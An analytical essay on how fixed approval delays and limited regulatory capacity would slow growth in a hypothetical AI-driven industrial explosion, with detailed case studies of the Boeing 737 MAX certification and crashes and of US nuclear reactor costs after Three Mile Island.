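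An approval delay keeps factories a fixed number of years behind the newest designs, and the faster designs improve, the larger the resulting gap in quality. If designs doubled in quality every year, a five-year wait would leave factories building machines one thirty-second as good as the newest ones, though the quality of what they built would still double every year. A rival country with no waiting period would always have machines 32 times as good, which might matter more militarily than the growth rate.

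A delay leaves the growth rate unchanged only if progress is steady and the wait is constant. With a five-year wait, if AI raised the pace of improvement from 2% a year to 10%, buyers would notice five years later. If the pace kept rising, buyers would always see the slower pace of five years before. A lengthening wait does more damage. If approval took six months longer with every passing year, products in use would improve at only half the rate of new designs. If a regulator suddenly moved from a five-year process to a seven-year one, no new design would reach buyers for two years.

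### Each generation waits for the last

The delay recurs with each generation of hardware if engineers can't develop the next one until the current one is in service. With six months of design and five years of approval, a full cycle takes 5.5 years. If each generation is twice as good as the last, quality improves by 13% a year. Without the approval stage, it would quadruple every year.

AI that designed ten times as fast would shorten the cycle only from 5.5 years to 5.05. Larger improvements in each generation would help more, but with a 5.5-year cycle, each generation would have to be 45 times as good as the last to match a doubling every year.

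Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" for the time one round of such a loop takes, and argues that models of AI progress have neglected it. Many of those models predict a singularity, in which the quantity they track reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord proves that, however large the improvement per round, this can happen in a loop with separate steps only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. He writes about AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any loop.

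One of his examples comes from Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers running on computers would take over the work of doubling computing speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year, then in six months, and so on. After four years the model reaches infinity. Adding a five-year approval to each round changes the steps to 7 years, 6 years, 5.5 years and so on, so the first ten doublings take 54 years. (Chips need no such approval, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

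Growth can still be rapid when there is a minimum generation time. Ord shows that progress eventually becomes exponential if each generation improves on the last by a fixed proportion, and linear if each adds a fixed amount. If the proportional gain increases from one generation to the next, growth can be faster than exponential, though it never reaches infinity. He considers a minimum likely in AI research, where a better training method may take months to develop and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines may take decades. A fixed approval time would impose a legal minimum on the generation time for hardware.

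It is less clear how often hardware is in this position. Engineers can usually learn from a prototype on a test stand, and if that teaches them enough, they can design several generations while the first one waits for approval. The delay then holds up only the design awaiting approval, and growth recovers. Makers of robots and machine tools, which mostly need no prior approval, can put each generation to work immediately. But a reactor developer who needs operating data must first get permission to operate a reactor.

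### A fixed number of decisions a year

So far, everyone has waited the same length of time. Suppose instead that a regulator can decide at most ten applications a year. The application rate starts at ten a year and rises smoothly, doubling every year.

| Years since the start | Applications received | Applications decided | Still waiting | Wait for a new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 5 months |
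| 2 | 43 | 20 | 23 | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 101 | 30 | 71 | 7 years |
| 4 | 216 | 40 | 176 | 18 years |
| 5 | 447 | 50 | 397 | 40 years |

The queue grows from a seemingly harmless size after one year to about 40 years of work after five, even though the regulator has not slowed down.

In exponential growth, each year's addition is proportional to what already exists. The regulator approves at most ten plants a year, however many exist, so the number of approved plants grows linearly at best. Ten more plants are an increase of 20% when there are 50, 10% when there are 100 and 1% when there are 1,000. The growth rate therefore falls toward zero even if the regulator approves every application.

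In practice, applications might not keep doubling. If only approved plants can build more plants, the shortage of approvals would also slow applications, and the queue would be shorter. The number of approved plants would still rise by only ten a year.

A one-off increase in approval capacity makes little difference. A regulator that could decide 20 applications a year from the start would reach the same 18-year wait in year five instead of year four. Each doubling of capacity adds one more year of growth, and a tenfold increase adds a little over three. Approvals keep rising exponentially only if capacity keeps growing too. If capacity grew by 20% a year, the number of approved plants would eventually grow by 20% a year, however quickly robots could build them. Whether an agency could expand that fast depends partly on hiring and on how much of the reviewing it may hand to AI.

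Industry can grow faster than the number of approvals. One product certificate can cover a million robots, and even where every site needs its own permit, firms could make each site bigger. If the average plant doubled in size every year, ten permits a year could support annual doubling of industry as long as firms could find the land and manage the plants. Applicants would therefore presumably prefer one enormous factory to a hundred small ones, even where the small ones were cheaper to run.

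### When a lag only postpones growth

Several writers on explosive growth argue that delays of a few years do not matter much in the long run. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, predict that AI able to replace human researchers would probably deliver a century of technological progress in under a decade. They calculate that this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, and expect it to grow at least ten-million-fold. They concede that extra research could take a fixed few years to produce new technology, but say this lag would delay the start of the rapid decade, not cancel it. Erdil and Besiroglu draw a similar distinction between delaying growth and dampening it, and Binder says much the same about the time firms need to adopt AI.

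The claim is right when only the design has to wait for approval, because the curve of progress then moves a few years to the right and keeps its shape. It is also right for site permits if applicants can file early enough and the permit office can keep up with the applications.

If every finished machine must wait a fixed time for approval, the growth rate is permanently lower. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example, which leaves out permits, where automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them work on making more factories. The stock then grows 1.75-fold every two years, or 32% a year, and doubles in about 2.5 years. If each finished factory stood idle for four years awaiting permission to operate, the stock would grow by 18% a year and take 4.2 years to double. Factories would still multiply far faster than they do today, but the growth would no longer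 be explosive.

The claim fails when each generation of hardware has to wait for the last, because the delay recurs each time. On a cycle of 5.5 years, a decade has room for one complete generation and most of a second. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a related problem, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work because experiments have to be done one after another. They model this by letting the speed of progress rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then yields technological growth of 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade. They admit that this is close enough to leave the conclusion in doubt, especially if new ideas also become harder to find. Their formula still lets progress speed up without limit as research effort grows, which a fixed approval period would not allow.

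The claim covers a fixed lag of a few years, so it doesn't apply to a queue at a regulator with fixed capacity, where the lag grows from a few months to decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow permitting would be so damaging, economically and militarily, that some country would waive the requirements. That is a prediction about governments, and the mathematics of lags isn't evidence for or against it.

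Their other argument is that overall progress depends on the average pace across fields, not on the slowest one. They write that medicine and particle physics could stand still and the world could still get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. This is fair if progress is measured by counting discoveries. It also applies when approvals delay the designs of a few products while the others improve freely.

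The average is less reassuring for output, because its weights change. In the earlier example, where the frozen sector starts with a tenth of spending and the elasticity is 0.5, the economy at first grows at 90% of the unfrozen part's rate. After the unfrozen part has doubled six times, the economy grows at only 12% of that rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that a sector can shrink as its productivity rises, so one cannot simply add up average rates over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the weak-link argument to AI research itself.

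Inside the growth loop, industries need one another's products in roughly fixed amounts. If the wait is also fixed, neither the average growth rate nor the slowest one gives the correct doubling time. In the earlier example, where 6% of an industry's new capital waits five years, the doubling time is 1.3 years because firms can order the slow items early and in larger numbers. Averaging the growth rates of waiting and non-waiting capital would give just over 0.7 years, and using the slowest rate would give 2.6.

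Ordering early does not help if the regulator will approve only ten power stations a year and nothing else can supply the electricity. The rest of the loop can then grow quickly only until it has used up the spare power. After that, each year it grows only by as much as ten new power stations can supply. Whether approvals would limit growth this much depends on how many decisions real regulators make and how easily applicants can avoid needing a new approval.

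## The Boeing 737 MAX: approval of a derivative design and its consequences

In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a derivative design, a new version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. The FAA reviews such designs mainly for what has changed. Boeing chose this route partly because an entirely new aircraft would have cost more to develop and required more pilot training. Two MAXs crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board. The first MAX models had gone from first flight to approval in about a year, but one of the next two took more than five years and the other more than eight.

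### How an airliner gets its certificate

In the United States, a large airliner goes through these steps:

1. The maker applies to the FAA. The aircraft has to meet the rules in force on that date, as long as the maker finishes within five years. After that it needs an extension or must accept newer rules.
2. The FAA and the maker settle the certification basis, which is the list of rules that apply. If the design has features that the rules did not foresee, such as the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787, the FAA writes special conditions for them.
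3. They agree how the maker will show compliance with each rule (by calculation, laboratory test or flight) and which findings the FAA will leave to approved employees of the maker.
4. The maker builds test aircraft and gathers the evidence, including an assessment of what would happen if each system failed. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours.
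5. Once the FAA considers the design mature enough, it issues a type inspection authorization, and its own pilots begin to take part in the test flights.
6. A separate group at the FAA decides how much training pilots need.
7. The FAA issues the type certificate. The maker also needs a production approval to build copies, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. Foreign authorities carry out their own reviews, which are usually shorter.

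Engineering and regulatory work overlap in nearly all of this process. A careful manufacturer would run most of the tests even if no law required them, and FAA engineers review early results while the manufacturer is still designing other parts. A delay is clearly due to the regulator only when a finished aircraft is waiting for a decision.

### How a derivative keeps older rules

A maker that modifies an approved aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the existing type certificate. Under the changed-product rule (14 CFR 21.101), which dates from 2000, the modified aircraft must by default meet the rules in force when the maker applies for the change. Older rules still apply if the FAA decides that the change is not significant. Even after a significant change, the maker can keep an older rule if the change does not affect that part of the aircraft, or if meeting the newer rule would add little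 to safety or be impractical. These exceptions allow grandfathering, in which a derivative meets older rules than a new design would have to meet. The maker needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing used the rule. Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous 737. In July 2012 the FAA decided that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so the newest rules applied unless Boeing obtained exceptions.

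One exception concerned cockpit warnings. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots prioritize them. Boeing staff knew that the 737's older warning lights would not meet the latest rule. In an internal presentation in June 2012, they warned that having to comply would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. They planned to argue that compliance was impractical because the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and wanted the finance staff's help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument. The 737 remained the only Boeing airliner on sale without such a system.

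After the crashes, the FAA convened a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, and that the rule worked well for individual changes but did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted. The rule also had no test for when an old design could no longer support modern safety features.

### Why Boeing modified the 737 again

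As late as January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that the company would probably design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade. Airbus had just launched the A320neo, also a derivative design, with engines expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing launched the MAX in August. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites an industry analyst's estimate that fitting new engines to the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion to develop a new aircraft.

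The MAX took five and a half years from launch to certification. The 787, Boeing's most recent all-new airliner, took seven years and four months. Most of the 22-month difference arose before first flight. Boeing had planned to fly the 787 in 2007, but shortages of fasteners, unfinished work by suppliers and a weakness where the wings join the body delayed its first flight to December 2009. Testing and approval then took 20 months for the 787 and 13 for the MAX. If the 787 had flown on schedule and still needed 20 months, it would have been certified five years after launch, sooner than the derivative MAX.

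Most of the regulatory work on the MAX took place while Boeing was still engineering the plane. The FAA and Boeing were still discussing exceptions in February 2014, two years after Boeing applied, but the first MAX did not fly until January 2016. Boeing made its first delivery to an airline in 2017, the year it had promised at launch, so the review caused no visible delay.

Boeing's decision is therefore only weak evidence that approval rules push companies towards small changes to approved products. Competition and development costs favoured a derivative anyway, and Airbus had made the same choice under European rules. The aircraft's warning system is stronger evidence, because Boeing kept an outdated one to limit costs, delays and training. If AI made it much cheaper to design and tool up for a new aircraft, approval and pilot training would make up a larger share of the remaining cost.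 That would probably make derivatives more attractive relative to new designs.

### The flight-control software and the pilots' training

The FAA uses five levels, A to E, to grade the training pilots need to move between versions of an aircraft. Level B means a computer lesson, and the higher levels require training devices or simulators. Boeing made level B a design objective for the MAX. It had promised Southwest Airlines, a large 737 operator, $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions.

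The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. The new position made the nose more likely, in some manoeuvres, to pitch up towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Safety rules require the pilot's controls to give steady resistance as a stall approaches. Boeing met the requirement with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

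Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, and only if two different kinds of sensor agreed. In 2016, after test flights showed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing extended the software to those conditions and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS now relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and would do so again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. One of its test pilots took ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic".

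The training objective influenced how Boeing presented the software. Notes from a 2013 company meeting include a warning that calling MCAS a new function could increase certification and training requirements. In 2016 the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who set the training requirements did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

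The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argues that the MAX's derivative status also affected its engineering. Boeing's staff wanted to minimise the effect of new features on systems the FAA had already certified, so they treated MCAS as a separate addition and did not examine closely enough how its failure would affect the rest of the aircraft and the crew.

### Two crashes and a 20-month grounding

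On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew, who had never heard of it, dealt with several warnings at once.

That December, the FAA estimated that MAXs could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In February 2019 an internal FAA review found that MCAS complied with the regulations. On 10 March Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. US and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft.

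Within days, regulators around the world had grounded the MAX. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. Technical work clearly took up part of that time. Boeing had to rewrite MCAS so that it compared readings from two sensors and did not activate repeatedly, and reviewers found further faults in the flight computers and wiring. Boeing also dropped its objection to simulator training. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that even during recertification Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

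By January 2020, Boeing had put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion. The analyst's estimates suggest that the company had saved about $7 billion by not designing a new aircraft.

### Delegation and the 2020 reform law

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises Boeing employees to make many findings on its behalf, in a system called Organization Designation Authorization. Delegation partly solves the problem of a regulator with fixed approval capacity, because a company that submits more designs can also employ more people to review them. But those people work for the applicant. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

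The FAA office that supervised this system at Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation's account of an investigation by the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the agency's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models.

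In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers must now disclose safety-critical information about new systems, including changes made late in development. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions that depend on those assumptions. It also has more control over which employees a maker appoints to act on the FAA's behalf, and can fine companies that interfere with their work. The law also required the FAA to revise the changed-product rule so that reviewers consider a modified aircraft as a whole.

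The FAA also withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAXs, and later did the same for the 787. By October 2026 Boeing could again certify individual aircraft, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*.

Congress later relaxed one part of the law. From 27 December 2022, the FAA could no longer certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which threatened the two MAX models still waiting for approval. Congress exempted them that week. In return, Boeing had to add a further check on the angle sensors and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. New MAXs must have these features by October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The exemption came only four years after the first crash, which supports the reply that governments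 waive rules when the stakes are high enough. But Congress waived one requirement for new versions of an aircraft already in service, which is easier than waiving the review of something entirely new.

### The MAX 7, MAX 10 and 777X in late 2026

The long waits came after the crashes. All the aircraft in this table except the 787 are derivatives that use amended type certificates.

| Aircraft | First flight | Certificate | Time between them |
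|---|---|---|---|
| 787-8 | December 2009 | August 2011 | 1 year 8 months |
| 737 MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 1 year 1 month |
| 737 MAX 9 | April 2017 | February 2018 | 10 months |
| 737 MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 8 years 5 months |
| 737 MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| 777-9 | January 2020 | None by mid-November 2026 | More than 6 years 9 months |

In 2018 Boeing planned to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2020. By the time the plane first flew, the target was 2023, according to tv3.lt's *Po metų vėlavimų*. The FAA certified it on 20 October 2026, and the Canadian airline WestJet expects to put it into service in early 2027. Boeing's announcement, reprinted by Investing News Network as *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family*, describes the plane as the first airliner certified to the full extent of the 2020 law. The programme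 took nearly 1,000 test flights and tens of thousands of pages of documents.

Some of the delay was technical. Asianet Newsable's *FAA Clears Boeing’s MAX 10 After Long Wait* lists the wider MAX crisis, a fault in the engine anti-ice system and a software glitch that appeared in September 2026. The glitch interrupted certification, but the FAA decided that Boeing did not have to fix it before the aircraft was certified. The anti-ice fault delayed certification much longer. If pilots left the system on in dry air, it could overheat the engine inlet until parts broke off. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption for the MAX 7, then withdrew the request in January 2024, weeks after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight.

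The MAX 10 took 51 months longer to certify than the MAX 8. The FAA certified the MAX 10 33 months after Boeing withdrew the exemption request, so redesigning the anti-ice system could account for at most 33 of the extra months. The other 18 or more would come from stricter review, slow paperwork at Boeing and other problems, but the public record does not show how much each contributed. The anti-ice delay was also partly regulatory. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 had the same fault, and the FAA let them keep flying as long as pilots limited their use of the system, but the fault delayed the new models because they still needed certificates.

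Meanwhile Boeing kept building the models that were already certified, and had delivered nearly 2,500 MAXs by the end of September 2026. Airlines could not get the largest and smallest versions but could still buy the others, much as a growth loop could keep copying approved machines while newer ones awaited approval. After the panel blew out, however, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month, a limit it has since raised to 47. A regulator that loses confidence in a manufacturer can therefore limit production of approved designs as well as delay new ones.

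The 777X, a larger and heavily modified version of the 777, is in a worse position. Boeing launched it in 2013 with a new wing and new engines, and expected to deliver it in 2020. After a test aircraft pitched unexpectedly in flight in December 2020, the FAA refused to start its own certification flights because it did not consider the design mature. It allowed those flights to begin in July 2024. A month later Boeing stopped the test flights after finding broken parts in the structure connecting the engine to the wing.

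In September 2026 Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced another delay to the 777X and attributed it to the pending approval of its GE9X engines (*Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*). The FAA first certified the engine in 2020, so the pending approval presumably concerns later modifications. On 27 October Ortberg said that the FAA had still not authorised Boeing to complete the certification flights (东方财富网, *波音首席执行官表示：仍未获得美国联邦航空管理局（FAA）授权完成777X飞行测试认证*, 2026). Emirates, which has ordered 270 of the aircraft, hopes to receive its first three to five in late 2027 (Khaleej Times, *Emirates hopes to get up to five Boeing 777X jets next year*, 2026). Lufthansa is keeping its older A340s until summer 2027 to cover the gap (ch-aviation, *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*).

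These cases moderately support the idea that approvals take longer after a shortcut leads to deaths. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 resemble models that the FAA had approved in about a year, and the stricter process came directly from the crashes. The 777X is weaker evidence because its engine and structural faults would have caused delays under the old system too. The pandemic and Boeing's quality problems also complicate the comparison. Some of the restrictions were later eased. Congress waived the alerting requirement within two years, and Boeing recovered some of its delegated powers. This differs from a regulatory ratchet, in which rules tend only to tighten, as nuclear regulation is usually described as having done after the Three Mile Island accident.

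### The safety case for derivatives

There are good safety reasons to let makers build on approved designs. Test flights can't directly demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. If a system never failed in 2,000 hours of flying, roughly the length of the MAX 10 test programme, we could be 95% confident only that it fails less often than about once every 670 hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 15 million hours annually. That experience exposes rare faults that engineers failed to predict, and a derivative benefits from it wherever the parts and their use stay the same. Pilots who switch between versions are also less likely to make mistakes if the cockpits work alike.

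Certifying an aircraft as a new design does not guarantee a more thorough review. In January 2013 regulators grounded the all-new 787 after two battery failures. US accident investigators blamed flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate FAA oversight, much as later investigators did with the MAX. A committee advising the US transportation secretary asked a range of experts whether a new type certificate would have made the MAX safer, and all of them thought it would not. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", arguing that the MAX would have had to meet modern rules on features such as crew alerts if it had been certified as a new design.

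The engineer has the better argument on crew alerts, since Boeing had concluded that the old system would not meet the latest rule. It is less clear that a new certificate would have exposed the problem with MCAS, because the FAA would have relied on the same Boeing employees and accepted the same assumptions about pilots' reactions. Earlier versions of the 737 did not have MCAS, so the plane's long record could not have exposed the problem either.

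Operating experience would accumulate much faster in an industrial explosion. A million robots of one design, working round the clock, would reach a billion hours in six weeks. Engineers would soon discover rare faults, but by then all the robots could have them. The authorities would have to decide, as the FAA did after the Lion Air crash, whether to stop all the machines or let them run while the manufacturer prepared a fix.

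## Three Mile Island and the tightening of reactor rules

US utilities ordered more than 200 nuclear reactors, but new orders collapsed several years before a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, so the accident can't explain the collapse. The usual account is that the industry stopped growing because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added so many rules after the accident. Costs did rise steeply after 1979, partly because the rules changed while plants were half built.

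### Larger reactors and early orders

The first US power reactors produced tens of megawatts, or a couple of hundred at most. *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) reports that utilities bought plants of 600 to 800 megawatts between 1964 and 1967, and were building 1,000-megawatt plants after 1970. Westinghouse and General Electric had encouraged the rush with turnkey contracts, which guaranteed the price of a complete plant. The free-market research institute AIER (2026) describes a bandwagon effect among buyers. The two manufacturers lost money and stopped offering the contracts, so utilities and their customers had to pay for any cost overruns.

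Utilities were counting on demand for electricity to keep growing. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, US generating capacity more than quadrupled between 1955 and 1975, which works out to about 7% a year. At that rate, a utility needs twice as many power stations every ten years.

Licensing had two steps. A utility got a construction permit for a preliminary design, finished the design while it built the plant, and applied for an operating licence near the end. If the regulator adopted a new rule during the years of construction, the utility might have to change what it had already built.

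### The accident and the orders that followed

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

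The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until 1980. It ordered changes to emergency planning, operator training, control rooms and radiation protection. Ted Nordhaus, in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, counts hundreds of new requirements, on everything from containment to backup cooling. They applied to operating plants as well as to those under construction. Within nine months of the accident, plant owners had also founded an institute on their own initiative to raise operating standards, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

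Some of the rules from these years had nothing to do with the accident. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned for more than seven hours. According to an NRC timeline, that fire led to a series of new fire protection rules, the most detailed of which appeared in 1980. A utility finishing a reactor in 1981 had to deal with both sets of changes, so it is hard to say what the accident alone cost.

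### How a new rule raises the cost of a half-built plant

Suppose the regulator decides that the backup cables for an emergency pump must run through a separate room, and the builders have already installed them.

1. Engineers redraw the cable routes and check that the new ones don't interfere with pipes, supports or other safety systems.
2. The utility orders new parts, which the supplier has to test and document to nuclear standards.
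3. Workers tear out finished work and do it again.
4. Other crews wait for them, or crowd into whatever rooms are free.
5. Inspectors check the new work and its paperwork.
6. Interest builds up on all the money already spent, and the longer schedule exposes the plant to the next rule change.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) models how these effects multiply. In the model, *R* is the amount of work the builders do for each unit of finished plant, and *p* is their productivity compared with a well-run site. Materials and equipment cost *R* times as much, labour costs *R*/*p* times as much, and construction takes 0.3*R*/*p* + 0.7 times as long. The paper sets *R* at 1.327 and *p* at 0.75, which raises labour costs by 77% and adds almost 17 months to a six-year project. If the design had been complete from the start,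 *R* would be about 1.2 and labour costs would rise by 60%.

Longer construction also increases interest costs. If a utility spends evenly over six years and borrows at 10%, interest adds 37% to the cost of the plant by the time it opens. If the same spending is spread over 12 years, interest adds 93%.

Mid-construction changes do more damage in a fast-growing industry, because more of its capital is still being built at any given time. The reactors under construction in 1979 made up about a third of the entire US fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. If an industry doubles every year and its plants take a year to build, it has as much capacity under construction as in operation.

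### How much of the cost came from the rules

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Nordhaus published the widest collection of reactor costs. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those built worldwide, according to their summary, the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. They used overnight costs, which leave out interest. US reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

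Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites the 2.8 figure as evidence that the NRC's power to order changes during construction raised costs more than any other regulatory tool after the accident. I don't think the figure is enough to show this.

The plants still unfinished in March 1979 included the most recent starts and the slowest of those begun in the early 1970s. Costs had already been climbing with each year's starts. A 2022 article from the Cato Institute puts the rise at 190%, nearly a tripling, for the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. The new rules did not ruin every project, since St. Lucie 2 in Florida, under construction during the accident, took only six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

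Koomey and colleagues raised different objections to the study. They argued that reactors can't be compared fairly without including interest, because long construction is one of the technology's main drawbacks. They also argued that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and that early demonstration reactors are a poor guide to modern ones. In *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (Reimers, 2016), Lovering replied that financing differs so much between countries that including it would hide the trends she wanted to see, and that US overnight costs rose even after correcting for longer construction. Overnight cost is the better measure of what a rule adds in labour and equipment, but interest matters a great deal to a utility deciding whether to order a reactor. Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of US plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65%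 for those begun a decade later, according to *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020).

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that across 107 US reactors, costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. For three of the four most common designs, the first plant was cheaper than the later ones. The researchers then split the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72% of the increase. Most of the extra money paid for people's time, which fits a 1980 estimate from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, cited by the Institute for Progress, that the volume of materials in a plant had generally grown by only 25 to 50% since the early 1970s.

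To estimate the effect of safety rules, they looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction, another 30% to redesign and other development work, and most of the rest to falling productivity on site for other reasons. The first 30% covers only the direct costs of a structure that accounts for 3 to 4% of the plant, though people often quote it as regulation's share of nuclear cost growth. Four-fifths of the building's cost increase came after 1987.

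The division between regulation and poor productivity is also partly a judgement. Builders placed far less steel and concrete per hour in 1980 than in 1979, which suggests that the response to the accident mattered. But in surveys from the period, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. In one survey, 27% of the lost time was spent waiting for missing tools and materials, which safety rules don't require. Some of the other lost hours probably followed from rule changes, through rework and low morale, so 30% may be too low for the containment building.

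Forsyth and colleagues compare two cost models of a 1,144-megawatt reactor entering service in 1987. A well-run project cost $1.46 billion and took six years, while the median project cost $2.53 billion and took just over eight. Both faced the same regulator, though a late rule change could hurt one project more than another. With interest at 4%, the gap is $1.31 billion, which the model divides as follows.

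| Cause | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 41% | 28% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 19% |
| Regulator | 22% | 13% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 40% |

The regulator's 22% share assumes that the NRC caused all rework from unfinished designs. The agency did often order design changes in those years, but utilities also chose to start building before their designs were ready, which would make 22% too high. The comparison also leaves out everything that regulation added to the cost of the well-run plant, which would make the figure too low.

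### Whether regulation stopped the growth

US reactor orders collapsed before the accident, which is the biggest problem for the claim that the rules that followed it stopped the industry. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of US cancellations came before the accident.

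Weak demand explains much of this. After the oil shock and the recession of 1973–74, growth in electricity use fell from about 7% a year to around 2.5%. A utility that had planned to double its capacity in ten years now needed only 28% more. Borrowing also became expensive. The interest rate US banks charged their best customers passed 20% in 1980. Time's *Pulling the Nuclear Plug* describes how the Washington Public Power Supply System, which had postponed or cancelled four of its five planned reactors, defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983.

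Nordhaus has a good answer to the point about costs before 1979, which is that regulation was already tightening. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that reactor licensing required full environmental reviews, and licensing stopped for almost two years. By his figures, reactors finished under the resulting rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. But 25% is small next to a near-tripling of costs, even allowing for other safety rules of the period. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* reports that costs had also risen 15 to 20% from March 1967 to March 1968, and lists wages, materials, interest and changing interpretations of safety requirements among the causes.

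In 1984 the Congressional Office of Technology Assessment blamed the decline in reactor orders on uncertain demand, high capital costs, operating problems, tighter regulation and public opposition, in a passage quoted in the National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992). These causes made one another worse. A year's delay to meet a new rule cost far more when interest rates were high, and a utility with spare capacity had little reason to hurry. Regulation probably helped deter new orders in the 1980s, but weak demand would have ended most ordering even without it.

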